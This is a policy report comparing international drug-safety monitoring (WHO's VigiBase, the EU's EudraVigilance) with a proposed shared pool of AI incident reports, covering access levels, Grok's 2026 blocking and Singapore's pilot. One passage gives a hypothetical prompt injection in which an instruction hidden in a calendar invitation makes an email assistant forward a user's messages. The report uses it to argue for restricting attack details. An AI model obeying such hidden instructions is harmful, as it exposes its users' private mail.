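Telling the centres first gives them time to look at their own reports before patients and journalists start asking questions. But the public has to wait, for about six months in the nintedanib case. Early notice also helps only if someone acts on it. Malaysia belongs to the programme, yet its regulator learned of the nintedanib signal from the manufacturer.

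### What members and outsiders can see

National centres can look for safety problems themselves instead of waiting for UMC to find them. VigiLyze, which is free for them, lets them search all of VigiBase, list individual cases and calculate whether a drug and a reaction appear together unusually often. The calculation uses data from the centre's own country by default, but staff can switch to any group of countries and get a new result in seconds. Before a drug goes on sale at home, they can look up what has happened to patients elsewhere.

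A centre can also store its assessment of a possible signal in VigiLyze and share it. Other members then see the assessment when they search for a similar drug and reaction, so they don't have to repeat the work. *Your window to a world of global safety insights*, from Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC), quotes the head of Eritrea's centre, whose team had almost finished identifying its first signal but lacked the confidence to flag it. The team asked UMC for help and now shares its signals with other members. UMC uses the quotation to promote its own software, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

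The public gets much less, through a website called VigiAccess where anyone can search for a substance and see which side effects people have reported and how often. Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC)'s *VigiAccess API* says that the data appear only by continent, substance and age group, and that nobody can use them to compare the safety of two medicines because they don't include how many people took each one. Companies and researchers can license data on individual cases if UMC approves them. UMC still withholds the written accounts, medical histories and laboratory results, according to its *VigiBase Extract Case Level*.

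The Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC) gives two reasons for these limits in *How to understand data on side effects*. It looks after the data but doesn't own them, so it has to respect many countries' privacy laws and the agreements between WHO and the members. It also considers it irresponsible to publish raw suspicions without a scientific explanation. Removing names isn't enough to protect patients, so UMC forbids users to publish a patient's age, sex and country together. In a country of 50,000 people, neighbours may well recognise a 34-year-old woman with a rare disease from those details.

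Restrictions on a record can fail when someone passes it on. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected side effects. EMA's *Letter to QPPVs International Transfer of ICSRs from EV and GDPR* (2022), addressed to drug companies' safety officers, describes how some companies downloaded written accounts of cases from EudraVigilance and sent them, unredacted, to the US Food and Drug Administration. The accounts ended up on two public American websites. A shared pool of AI harm records would need rules that bind everyone who receives a copy, and removing personal details before sending a record would be safer still.

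### Who decides what to do

Each national authority decides whether to respond to a WHO signal by changing a label, warning doctors, restricting a medicine or withdrawing it, because UMC has no regulatory power. Authorities can reasonably reach different decisions from the same evidence, because a drug's benefits depend on how common the disease is and what other treatments are available.

Switzerland shows that a small country outside the EU can act on warnings from abroad. Swissmedic, the Swiss medicines regulator, evaluated 153 signals in 2025, most of them from international sources. About three quarters needed some measure, usually a change to the product information, and Swissmedic carried out 279 procedures with companies to implement the measures. It could insist on those changes because companies need Swissmedic's authorisation to sell a medicine in Switzerland. Most countries don't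 require a comparable licence for general-purpose AI models.

Some authorities publish suspicions at an earlier stage. The Saudi medicines regulator listed well over a hundred possible signals for April to June 2026 and marked each as pending or closed, so other countries can see what it is working on (SFDA, 2026). But the closed signals are marked only "validation process ended", so readers can't tell whether the drug was cleared or the suspicion confirmed. A public list of AI warnings should include the result of each investigation.

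The EU goes further than the WHO programme because its members make many of these decisions together. EMA and the national authorities split the monitoring of EudraVigilance and send confirmed signals to a common committee, the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC). EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) gives the latest figures.

| Stage in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Reports received about medicines on the market | 1,765,581 |
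| Potential signals that EMA reviewed | 1,201 |
| Potential signals that EMA passed to the PRAC | 33 |
| Signals that the PRAC assessed, including 27 from national authorities | 60 |
| – Outcome: change to the product information | 26 |
| – Outcome: routine monitoring is enough | 12 |
| – Outcome: formal EU-wide review (a "referral") | 1 |
| – Still under assessment at the end of the year | 21 |

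Fewer than 3% of EMA's potential signals reached the PRAC in 2025, but two thirds of the assessments it completed led to new product information. The PRAC only makes recommendations, but companies are expected to follow them wherever in the EU they sell the medicine. A referral can also end in a European Commission decision that binds every member state.

The 2025 referral concerned a live vaccine against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease, after some elderly people needed hospital treatment. European regulators stopped its use in people aged 65 and over, then lifted that restriction in July and advised giving the vaccine only to people at significant risk of infection. In August, American regulators suspended the vaccine's licence.

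EMA also tried having companies look for signals in EudraVigilance. Between February 2018 and December 2025, they sent 61 separate notifications. Regulators considered 13 of them valid and confirmed one, and the EU has dropped the requirement. Companies sometimes find harms, as nintedanib's manufacturer did, but this record suggests that a shared database of AI harms should employ its own analysts and not rely on developers to flag harms.

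The WHO arrangement is the more realistic starting point for AI. A committee like the PRAC depends on decades of shared EU law, and most relying states share no such law with each other or with the countries that test models. States outside the EU can still use the PRAC's work because EMA publishes its recommendations every month, and an AI institute could publish its own at little cost.

### Deciding who sees what about an AI fault

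A shared pool of AI harm reports could have three levels of access, modelled on EudraVigilance. According to EMA's *Access to EudraVigilance data*, national regulators in the European Economic Area see every part of a report, companies see a defined set of details about their own medicines, and the public sees a smaller set. Regulators elsewhere can request the details that WHO receives, for instance while they investigate a medicine.

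| Who has access | What they see | Why access stops there |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | The product and model, the versions and languages with the fault, the type of harm, advice for users, the state of the investigation | No limit needed |
| Authorities in the pool | Coded case reports without names or conversations, usage figures, test questions and results, each country's response | Rare combinations of details can identify a person, and usage figures are commercially sensitive |
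| The centre that received the report, and the investigators | Full conversations, contact details, the deployer's instructions to the model, working methods of attack | Privacy, trade secrets and the risk of helping attackers |

The existence of a warning should almost never be secret, even if some of the details are. Suppose an attacker can make an email assistant forward a user's messages by hiding an instruction in a calendar invitation. The public warning can include advice to disconnect calendars from the assistant. Authorities can learn which versions have the fault and how many people use them. Only the developer and the investigators need the hidden instruction itself. Once the developer has fixed the fault, the pool can release the instruction to the other authorities too.

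Trade secrets need a similar limit. Most companies would probably declare a whole report confidential if they could. A company should have to mark the specific passages and explain what a competitor would gain from them, and the authority should decide whether those passages stay confidential.

Privacy is harder to protect for AI than for medicines in one respect. UMC can hide a patient's country by showing only the continent, but an AI warning has to name the language in which the fault occurs. If nearly all speakers of Language L live in two countries, readers can infer that the patient probably lives in one of them. The public version should therefore leave out individual patients and describe only the product and the fault.

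Private details are easier to remove from a report of an AI fault than from a report of a drug reaction, which loses much of its value without the patient's history. Staff can rewrite the question to include the child's age and weight and the strength of the syrup, but nothing else about the family. Any authority can then put that question to the model and check the answer itself.

### What a relying state can do

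A warning is useful to a relying state only if the state can act on it. Most governments can respond in five ways, which need different amounts of evidence.

| Response | Evidence needed | Whose cooperation it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Warn users | A credible serious case, and advice on what to do instead | Nobody's |
| Suspend public-sector use | A serious suspicion, and a way to manage without the system | Nobody's, if the contract allows it |
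| Ask the evaluating institute to retest | A question that reproduces the fault, with the version and settings if known | The institute's, and often the developer's |
| Attach conditions | Tests showing that the condition would prevent the harm | The deployer's, unless a law or contract compels it |
| Block the service | Severe or widespread harm that milder measures haven't stopped | Internet providers' and app shops' |

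How much evidence a government should wait for depends mostly on how much damage a mistake would do. If it removes an AI assistant from its clinics for two weeks and the suspicion proves wrong, the clinics lose two weeks of convenience. Wrongly blocking a service cuts off everyone who used it for something harmless, and a government that blocks too readily will struggle to persuade companies that it acts on evidence. People can also get round a block with a virtual private network (VPN), and blocking doesn't affect models they have already downloaded.

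The most direct response for a state that has relied on another institute's test is to ask for a retest, but it usually has no right to one. An institute that tests for help with cyberattacks may also have no staff who can judge medical advice, let alone in Language L. The request is more likely to succeed if the state supplies the questions, the correct answers and someone to mark the results. It would be better still to include a right to request a retest in any agreement to rely on the institute's findings. If the institute refuses, the state can test the product as an ordinary customer, but it may not be able to access old versions or switch off the safeguards to see how the product behaves without them.

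A small country has little leverage over a foreign developer. If meeting Country A's conditions costs Company D more than it earns there, Company D may leave, and Country A's citizens lose a service they wanted. The government has much more leverage over local deployers, such as the pharmacy chain, which can't move its shops abroad. It also controls its own purchases, which in a small country may be a large share of the market. Countries that share a language can send a joint request. A fault that a small country documents well may also interest a larger regulator that the developer has to take seriously.

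### The warning in the paracetamol case

When the overdose report arrives on 5 March 2027, Country A's national centre has one case and no statistics. But its staff can open the pharmacy chain's app and ask the mother's question. If the assistant gives the wrong dose 23% of the time, as in the invented tests (46 of 200 runs), staff who ask ten times have about a 93% chance of seeing the wrong dose at least once (1 − 0.77¹⁰).

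Even one such answer would justify asking the chain to switch off its dosing answers the same day, and warning parents. The warning might read:

> Do not use the pharmacy chain's advice assistant to work out a child's dose of medicine. Follow the leaflet or ask a pharmacist. If you have given your child more paracetamol than the leaflet allows, get medical help now, even if the child seems well.

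The last sentence matters because liver damage from paracetamol can take days to show. The advice to follow the leaflet also matters, because parents who stop trusting the app may otherwise guess the dose.

With one wrong dose in 200 runs with a dose calculator, the true rate could still be above 2%, or more than 20 wrong doses per 1,000 questions. Country A's conditions should therefore include a fixed limit as well as the calculator, so that the app never displays a dose above the maximum for the child's weight, whatever the model produces.

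Meanwhile, the centre sends the warning and the clean version of the question to the pool. The authority across the border, where people also speak Language L, can put the same question to its local assistants before any child there is harmed. Country A asks the evaluating institute to test Model M 2.1 in Language L with, say, 200 dosing questions covering different weights and medicines, and to repeat the test on the next version. If public clinics use another assistant based on Model M, the health ministry can stop them from using it to work out doses until the results arrive.

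Blocking Model M altogether would be hard to justify, because the fault concerns one kind of question and the chain can stop it. Blocking the chain's app would make sense only if the chain refused to act.

The warning shouldn't lapse automatically when version 2.1 is replaced on 20 March, because the new version may have the same fault. Country A can close the warning once the new version has passed the test, and should publish the test result at the same time.

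### Grok in January 2026

In January 2026 several governments had to respond to a fault in an AI system already in public use, and they had no shared pool of evidence to draw on. People on Elon Musk's social network X were using Grok, a chatbot from his company xAI, to make sexualised images of real women and children without their consent. Indonesia and Malaysia became the first countries to block Grok (Berry, 2026, *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*).

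Malaysia's communications regulator, MCMC, first sent formal notices to X Corp. and xAI on 3 and 8 January, according to Media Selangor's *MCMC temporarily restricts access to Grok AI in Malaysia* (2026). In the notices, it demanded technical safeguards and moderation to keep Grok within Malaysian law (TechNode Global, 2026). MCMC found the companies' response insufficient and restricted access to Grok on 11 January. In a statement carried by Bernama, it called the restriction "a reasonable precautionary measure".

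Indonesia had acted the day before, and neither country needed a new AI law to act. The Indonesian National Police's *Communication Ministry Temporarily Cuts Access to Grok AI to Protect the Public* (2026) and the state broadcaster RRI's *Indonesia Stops Grok AI Over Obscene Content* (2026) both date the minister's announcement to Saturday 10 January. The ministry also ordered X to explain itself, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs issued order suspending Grok*. VOI's *Komdigi Officially Breaks Access to Grok AI* reports that the ministry relied on a 2020 regulation covering private online services.

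Britain and the EU investigated instead. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. The European Commission opened its own on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which allows fines of up to 6%. A regulator that can threaten fines this large can leave a service running while it gathers evidence. Indonesia and Malaysia relied on blocking, which is faster but cruder.

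Malaysia lifted its restriction on 23 January, twelve days after imposing it. Ministry officials and MCMC had met representatives of X that Wednesday, and X then confirmed that it had put the required safeguards in place, according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026). Malaysia, a mid-sized market, thus got a meeting and a commitment within two weeks. The restriction may not have been the only cause, because X was under pressure from larger markets at the same time.

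The images were on a public social network and journalists covered them widely, so a pool would not have been needed to discover this harm. OECD's *Indonesia Blocks Grok AI Over Harmful Deepfake Content* (2026) uses news articles to classify the case as an incident involving psychological harm and breaches of rights. A pool also would not have given any government the power to block Grok, or compelled xAI to change it.

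A shared database could have helped with the decisions that followed. Malaysia had recorded 17 reports or complaints, including police reports and social media tags, according to Newswav's *Govt implements temporary ban on AI Grok to protect vulnerable groups*. Seventeen complaints give little indication of how large the problem was in Malaysia, or whether it was worse there than elsewhere. Comparable reports from other countries, with usage figures from xAI, would have made both easier to judge. A government that had heard nothing from its own citizens could have learned of MCMC's first notice on 3 January, a week before any government blocked Grok.

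The larger gain would have come when Malaysia reopened access. The Vibes' *MCMC lifts Grok access restrictions on X platform* reports that MCMC acted on X's clarifications and "initial confirmations", subject to continued monitoring. A test would have been stronger evidence than a company's assurance, and it was feasible. Authorities could have agreed on a set of requests using photographs of consenting adults, then checked whether Grok still complied in each country and language. They could also have compared what X had promised each of them.

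The pool could not have circulated the worst of the evidence, sexual images of children, because possessing them is a crime in most countries, even for a well-meaning analyst. Authorities would have had to exchange written descriptions and digital fingerprints of the images and leave the images themselves with the police.

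## Checking whether pooling protects countries with little capacity

Countries that can't monitor products well on their own should gain the most from a shared database. Malaysia, for example, needed other countries' cases to learn that nintedanib may damage the bowel. But the database can protect a country only if it contains evidence about the products and people there, and if someone in that country can act on a warning.

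### Where the reports come from

About 70% of the reports in VigiBase come from the Americas and Europe, which have roughly a quarter of the world's people. Panajotovikj and Mestres calculated each WHO region's share at the end of 2025, leaving out reports about COVID-19 vaccines.

| WHO region | Share of reports | Share of world population | Reports relative to population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 43.7% | 13% | 3.4 |
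| European | 26.7% | 12% | 2.2 |
| Western Pacific | 21.1% | 24% | 0.9 |
| South-East Asia | 4.1% | 26% | 0.2 |
| Eastern Mediterranean | 2.9% | 10% | 0.3 |
| African | 1.6% | 15% | 0.1 |

The Americas have sent about 30 times as many reports per person as the African Region and about 20 times as many as South-East Asia. People in poorer countries take fewer medicines, so reports per treatment would be a fairer measure and would probably show a smaller gap.

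Africa's share has grown slowly. *Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Africa* (Ampadu et al., 2016) counted 103,499 African reports by September 2015, or 0.88% of the total. The earlier percentage isn't strictly comparable because it includes North African countries that WHO assigns to the Eastern Mediterranean.

The pool now depends less on a few countries. Romanov, Baidikova and colleagues (2026), in *Global Pharmacovigilance*, found that the three largest contributors supplied 61.7% of reports in 2017–2019 and 45.5% in 2023–2025. The American share fell from 43.8% to 29.3%. But the other two countries in the latest top three, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, are also rich, so a less concentrated pool may still contain few reports from poor countries.

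### Harms that mostly affect one region

For some medicines, rich countries will never have much evidence to share. Arpraziquantel, for example, is a new treatment for young children with schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms. In November 2025, when Uganda was preparing to become the first country to introduce the medicine, its officials used the arpraziquantel safety plan to practise assessing such plans, according to WHO's *What is Pharmacovigilance?*. The European Medicines Agency had approved the plan, but Europe has hardly any schistosomiasis. If Uganda and its neighbours don't report side effects, VigiBase will have almost nothing about the medicine.

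Genes can also make a harm more common in some regions. The epilepsy drug carbamazepine occasionally causes Stevens–Johnson syndrome, in which the skin blisters and peels. In 2004 Chung and colleagues reported from Taiwan that all 44 of their patients with the syndrome carried a gene variant called HLA-B*15:02, compared with 3 of 101 patients who had taken the drug safely. The variant is common in parts of South-East Asia and rare in Europe. Doctors had long known about the reaction, but case reports could hardly have shown who was most at risk, because they seldom include genetic data.

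Even when a region reports a harm, reports from elsewhere can hide it. In an invented example, a pool holds 1,000,000 reports, of which 10,000 are about one drug and 5,000 mention a severe rash. If the drug and the rash were unrelated, about 50 reports would be expected to mention both. One region supplies 4% of the pool, including 400 of the drug's reports. A gene common in that region makes the drug cause the rash, which appears in 16 of those 400 reports, where 2 would be expected. In other regions the drug doesn't cause the rash, and 48 of the other 9,600 reports mention it by coincidence. The pool therefore has 64 reports that mention both, which is 1.28 times the expected number, compared with 8 times in the region alone.

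| Reports that analysts search | Observed | Expected | Information component | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The region alone | 16 | 2 | 2.72 | 1.88 |
| The whole pool | 64 | 50 | 0.35 | −0.06 |
| The whole pool, if the region supplied 25% of it | 138 | 50 | 1.45 | 1.17 |

A search of the region's own reports would produce a clear flag, but a search of the whole pool would miss it. In the last row, where the region's share of the reports is close to South-East Asia's share of the world's population, a search of the whole pool also produces the flag.

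UMC's ranking method, vigiRank, may also make regional harms harder to spot. It gives extra weight to drug-reaction pairs reported in several countries, which helps to filter out one country's reporting habits but also ranks a harm confined to one country lower. An AI pool that ranked faults by the number of countries reporting them would likewise give a low rank to faults in a language that only one country speaks. It should therefore run a separate search for each language and region.

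African authorities have begun to do this for medicines through the African Union Smart Safety Surveillance programme. It has built the continent's first shared store of safety data, according to *Global Perspective on the Evolution and Future of Pharmacovigilance* (Elhawary, Edwards and colleagues, 2026). The store is now moving to the new African Medicines Agency. Experts from the participating countries also meet to judge possible safety signals in the data, so a small authority doesn't have to assess each one alone. The Gates Foundation supports the programme, and the agency will need other funding if that support ends.

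### Harms that poorer countries found, and two that the pool did not

Reports from poorer countries have led to signals that rich countries were unlikely to find. In 2012 McEwen described 49 VigiBase cases of abnormal movements, such as muscle spasms, in people who had taken artesunate and amodiaquine. Doctors use this combination against malaria, mostly in Africa, so North America and Europe could have supplied few such cases.

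Egypt now assesses possible signals from its own reports. One linked seizures to pipazetate, a cough medicine then sold in Egypt but not in the United States. Another linked liver damage to nitazoxanide, which treats parasitic infections. The Egyptian Drug Authority's *Annual Safety Analysis Report (ASAR)* (2026) says officials presented both at an international conference in October 2025. Egypt cancelled products containing pipazetate that year, but the report doesn't say whether the signal was the reason.

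The decisive evidence against the malaria medicine Lapdap came from trials rather than pooled reports. British regulators licensed it in 2003, and several African countries then approved it. One of its ingredients, dapsone, can destroy red blood cells in people who lack an enzyme called G6PD, a deficiency that is common in parts of Africa. Experts had raised this concern early on. The manufacturer withdrew Lapdap in 2008, after trials of a related combination showed severe anaemia in patients with the deficiency. The countries that had relied on the British licence used the medicine for up to five years before anyone properly measured the risk.

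At least 66 children died of kidney failure in The Gambia in 2022 after taking syrups that probably contained diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent. According to Gambian officials and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a children's kidney specialist noticed the cluster and told the health ministry on 26 July. WHO warned other countries on 5 October. A faster exchange of reports might have helped after the specialist told the ministry, but VigiBase could hardly have been used to detect the cluster earlier. WHO had identified the four suspect products only in The Gambia, so other countries had no earlier cases to contribute.

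An AI pool would have the same weakness. If a company builds an assistant for a single small country, every case report will come from there. The pool can help investigators understand the fault, but someone in that country has to notice it.

### What happens after a warning

In *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) examined what countries do once a harm is known. They searched scientific databases, regulators' websites, a WHO database and textbooks for withdrawals between 1950 and 2014, graded the evidence behind each decision, and compared continents.

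| Finding | Result |
|---|---|
| Products withdrawn because of adverse reactions | 462 |
| Withdrawn worldwide | 43 (9%) |
| Withdrawn in only one country | 179 (39%) |
| Decisions that rested on anecdotal reports | 72% |
| Median time from the first reported reaction to the first withdrawal anywhere | 6 years |
| Middle half of those times | 1 to 15 years |

The time to withdrawal didn't consistently shorten over the decades, and products were significantly less likely to be withdrawn in Africa than on any other continent. An earlier study by the same team, *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs to which deaths have been attributed* (2015), covered 95 drugs withdrawn because of deaths. At least 16 of them were still on sale in some countries, and only about 5% had a recorded withdrawal in Africa.

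These results suggest that shared warnings don't protect everyone, but there are other explanations. Some of the medicines may never have been on sale in Africa. African authorities may also have withdrawn products without publishing a notice that researchers could find. Even rich countries with experienced regulators often respond differently to the same risk. Perry and colleagues (2019) compared safety warnings in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States over ten years and found that only about one in ten of the 680 safety problems led to warnings from all four regulators.

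The six-year median also doesn't show how long poorer countries wait, because it covers only the time until the first withdrawal anywhere. To measure their delay, researchers would have to record when each authority heard of a signal, whether the medicine was on sale there, and when the authority acted. Single cases give some idea of the delay. In June 2024, EU regulators recommended revoking the licence of obeticholic acid, a liver medicine, because a later trial had not confirmed its benefit. Egypt cancelled the medicine's licence in 2025, 6 to 18 months later. But the EU recommendation was based on a trial result, and an authority might well respond differently to a signal from case reports.

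Withdrawal is also a crude measure of protection, because most warnings lead to milder action. In 2025 Egypt cancelled three products, but it issued 28 safety alerts and sent 19 letters to health professionals. Counting only withdrawals would miss nearly all of this activity. Counting alerts is also imperfect, because doctors may never read them.

Researchers can't usefully compare these outcomes with outcomes outside the WHO programme, because almost everyone now lives in a member country. They could instead compare countries before and after joining, since countries joined in different years. But the effect of membership would still be hard to isolate, because a country often strengthens its own regulator at the same time, as Belize did.

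The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim for pooling than the usual one. Membership gives a country access to warnings about harms reported elsewhere, but it doesn't ensure that the country will act on them, and it offers little protection against a local harm that nobody reports.

### How Egypt tripled its reports

Egypt received 13,012 reports of suspected drug reactions in 2021 and 39,767 in 2025. With vaccines included, it recorded 51,285 cases in 2025, about 1.5% of the 3.5 million reports that Romanov and colleagues count for VigiBase that year. Egypt has about 1.4% of the world's people, so a lower-middle-income country can contribute reports in proportion to its population.

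The Egyptian Drug Authority attributes the growth to its work with hospitals, pharmacies and the public:

- It trained 4,422 health professionals in 2025 and gave about 61 awareness lectures.
- It taught staff in health institutions to enter cases directly into VigiFlow.
- It accepts reports online, by e-mail and through a hotline.
- It visited hospitals to investigate 11 reported cases in detail.

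This explanation is plausible, and it fits the Portuguese trial in which visits to doctors greatly increased reporting. But Egypt had no comparison group, so other causes, such as more reports from companies, may have contributed. The authority gives a separate result for only one activity, a training programme for pharmacists. In its seventh round, 96 of 125 participants completed every task. The seven rounds together produced 3,517 reports, a useful number but only a small part of the total.

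More reports don't necessarily mean better detection. In 2025, 81% of the drug reports concerned reactions that weren't serious. Nine in ten vaccine reports were about children under two, and about half of all vaccine reports mentioned fever, a common and usually harmless effect. Egypt's signal work is better evidence of improvement. Six signals reached the stage the authority calls "assessed for action" in 2025, and one of the authority's assessors spent a week at UMC in Sweden working on a possible signal from Egyptian reports.

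### What the 2026 resolution says is lacking

In resolution WHA79.11, WHO's members acknowledged that many developing countries are short of capacity and resources and are "contributing a disproportionately small share of global safety data", and that people are unequally protected as a result (Health Policy Watch's *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly*). Tanzania had put the proposal to WHO's Executive Board in February, arguing that a large proportion of deaths from adverse reactions occur in developing countries (Daily News' *Tanzania tables a resolution on Smart Pharmacovigilance for drug safety* (2026)).

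The resolution also names fragmented monitoring and unequal regulatory capacity as problems, according to WHO's *Member States establish joint process to support reforms of global health architecture*. Members committed to modernise their national systems, include patients' reports and train more staff. WHO will report on progress in 2028, 2030 and 2032.

But the resolution isn't binding and comes with no funding. Health Policy Watch reports that development aid for health fell by 21% between 2024 and 2025, so countries that depend on donors may find it harder to pay for safety monitoring just as they promise to improve it. Even before these cuts, some countries could not afford a working national system, which is why Isah, Opadeyi and colleagues (2023) looked for possible sources of funding.

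WHO's *The global smart pharmacovigilance strategy* argues that a safety system doesn't have to be complex to be effective. Under the strategy, a country concentrates on the medicines that matter most to it and uses other countries' work where it can. According to WHO's synopsis of the draft strategy, not every country would need to do everything. Sharing work this way makes sense for a national centre with two employees, provided that it still does the tasks that only people in the country can do.

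### What a relying state must still do itself

The minimum for medicines is small. In 2010 WHO and the Global Fund, which pays for much of the treatment of AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria in poor countries, agreed on five requirements, which UMC (2010) lists:

1. a national centre with at least one full-time employee, stable basic funding and a clear mandate
2. a national reporting system with its own form
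3. a database or another way to manage the reports
4. an advisory committee that can help to judge causes and handle a crisis
5. a plan for communicating with the public, both routinely and in a crisis

A country that applies to join the WHO programme must also submit at least 20 sample reports, according to UMC's *Joining the WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring* (2021). A country can meet these requirements without being able to protect its people. For example, one employee and 20 reports would not have been enough to discover what was poisoning the Gambian children.

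A relying state could leave much of the technical work on AI to a shared pool. It wouldn't need its own statisticians to search for patterns across countries, or its own engineers to examine a model's weights. But other tasks depend on local knowledge or local legal powers.

| Task | What others can do | What the relying state has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Collect reports | Supply the form and the software | Persuade hospitals, schools, banks and users to report |
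| Complete a report | Check for missing fields and duplicates | Call the reporter, obtain the conversation and protect the person's privacy |
| Identify the product | Maintain the dictionary of models and versions | Know which local services use each model |
| Reproduce a fault | Run thousands of tests and vary the settings | Write realistic questions in the local language and judge the answers |
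| Assess a foreign warning | Explain the evidence | Check whether the fault affects local products and users |
| Respond | Suggest measures that worked elsewhere | Choose a measure, order it if the law allows, and tell the public |

Judging answers in the local language is the hardest of these tasks to hand over. In the paracetamol case, a foreign engineer could run the mother's question 200 times without realising that 30 ml is the daily maximum, not a single dose. Machine translation might even correct the error. The state needs a fluent speaker who understands the subject, which for medical advice means a doctor or pharmacist.

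A made-up example gives a rough idea of how many staff a country would need. Suppose a country of 5 million people receives 300 AI reports a year and spends three hours on each, or 900 hours. Staff also check 40 warnings a year from the pool against local products, which takes ten hours per warning and adds 400 hours. Visits to hospitals and companies take another 300 hours. The total is 1,600 hours, or about one full-time job.

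One employee would still be too few, because warnings also arrive when that person is ill or on holiday. OpenAI's e-mail about the Medicare portal showed how a notification can lose days even in a government with plenty of staff. Two trained people who can stand in for each other would be a more sensible minimum. They would need to know how to interview a reporter, code a case, keep evidence safe and run a simple test repeatedly. They would also need people they can call on at short notice:

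- a doctor or pharmacist
- a cybersecurity specialist
- a lawyer who knows which measures the government can order
- fluent speakers of each main language

If outreach succeeded, two people would soon be too few. If the same country reported AI harm as often per head as Egypt reports suspected harm from medicines and vaccines, it would receive about 2,200 reports a year. At three hours each, these would take about 6,600 hours, or roughly four full-time jobs, not counting time spent on foreign warnings. The centre could save time by having a person review serious cases at once and only a sample of the rest.

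A state that saves money by collecting no reports can still receive warnings about faults that affect everyone, but it would lose protection against the faults that foreign tests are most likely to miss. In the invented pool described earlier, analysts traced the wrong doses to Language L because they had 24 reports in that language. For medicines, the African Region files about one thirtieth as many reports per person as the Americas. If the hospitals in the example had reported at one thirtieth of their rate, the pool would probably have held one report in Language L or none.

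Neighbouring countries that share a language could share some staff. Country A and the country across the border could jointly employ one pharmacist to test assistants in Language L, using the same set of questions for both. Each country would still need someone at home to take reports and a government office with the power to act on the results.

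## Setting up a shared pool for AI incidents

Governments that want a shared pool of AI incident reports have to decide who runs it, who may join and on what terms, who pays, who sees the reports and what contributors get back. In the medicines programme, funding is the most unusual of these arrangements, and it affects most of the others.

### How UMC is governed and paid for

UMC is based on a 1978 agreement between WHO and Sweden, and both appoint members of its board. It hires its own staff and earns its own money.

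Most of that money comes from licences for WHODrug, a dictionary of medicines. Drug companies use it to code the other medicines that patients take during clinical trials, and American and Japanese regulators expect those codes in the data they receive. Countries pay no fee to belong to the programme, so a poor country can join without budgeting for membership, and no single government can stop the work by withholding money.

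UMC relies on payments from the industry whose products it monitors, which is an obvious risk. In practice, a company that resented a signal could hardly punish UMC, because it would still need the dictionary and many other companies buy it too. A less obvious risk is that UMC gives paying customers more attention than it gives a national centre that pays nothing. UMC's income also depends on regulators, who could one day accept a free dictionary instead.

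Governments would have to fund an AI pool for at least the first few years, as Sweden did for the drug-safety pool. The AI pool could try to sell the dictionary of AI products described earlier, for example to banks, hospitals and insurers that want to know which model is behind a service, but no regulator requires such a dictionary and it would be nearly empty at first. Relying on a few large developers for income would also give each of them leverage over the pool. If five developers paid equal shares, losing one would cost the pool 20% of its income, compared with 0.1% if 1,000 licensees paid equal shares.

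### Singapore's proposal for a voluntary pilot

The closest thing to a plan for such a pool is a suggestion by Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, that interested countries start a small pilot for reporting AI incidents. He made it on 28 October 2026 at an online meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission, hosted by Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre. The meeting followed up the Finnish president's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Stubb and Støre had launched on 21 September with the support of more than 20 leaders. One of its requests is that governments share reports of serious safety incidents. The call is not binding, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) lists neither the United States nor China as a signatory.

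Wong argued that what governments know about the safety of frontier models comes mostly from the developers. But governments, businesses and other organisations use these models too, and they run into serious failures and near misses of their own. Such cases may fall outside every existing reporting duty and still teach others something. His example was aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*, he wanted to avoid building "an elaborate new international architecture from the outset" and proposed these steps:

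1. agree on common incident categories and on the information to share
2. work out how to collect and exchange that information securely
3. test what works and find the practical difficulties
4. consider a wider framework only after that

CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot* describes how Wong would organise the work. Small groups of countries from different regions would each develop practical tools. Countries would take part voluntarily and contribute according to their interests and capabilities, and the exchange would respect legitimate security and commercial concerns. The pilot looks like an interim step, since Wong had said three weeks earlier that international safeguards should ideally exist, perhaps under the United Nations, "but that will take time", as CNA's *‘No boom is forever’* reports.

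Wong's plan most resembles drug monitoring in its use of reports from users, because drug monitoring depends on doctors and pharmacists as well as manufacturers. A clinic whose AI triage assistant misread chest pain could submit a report under the plan, but not under most laws on frontier models. The plan also covers near misses, which the shared drug-safety database mostly leaves out.

The proposed pool has no host, budget or deadlines. Wong did not explain whether developers would take part or whether a country that joins would have to send anything. Wong also did not say how soon the country where the harm happened would hear about it, which is the most serious omission for a state that relies on the pool. Agreeing on categories first may also take longer than expected, since American agencies already use "near miss" differently from most people. It would be safer to start exchanging reports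 under provisional categories and revise the categories as cases come in.

Finland and Norway responded politely but noncommittally. Their joint statement promised that experts from interested countries would meet to consider ways to improve AI safety and security. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) points out that the statement gave no timetable and did not accept the pilot.

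InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports the two hosts' own preferences. In September, Stubb told Politico that he would personally like a new UN institution similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), while Støre saw the G7 and G20 as more focused places to make progress. Finland and Estonia have since asked for EU-wide measures to respond to serious AI incidents. Hungary wants a network of national contact points for cases where a company loses control of a model, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. Wong's pilot would fit alongside any of these proposals and does not have to wait for them.

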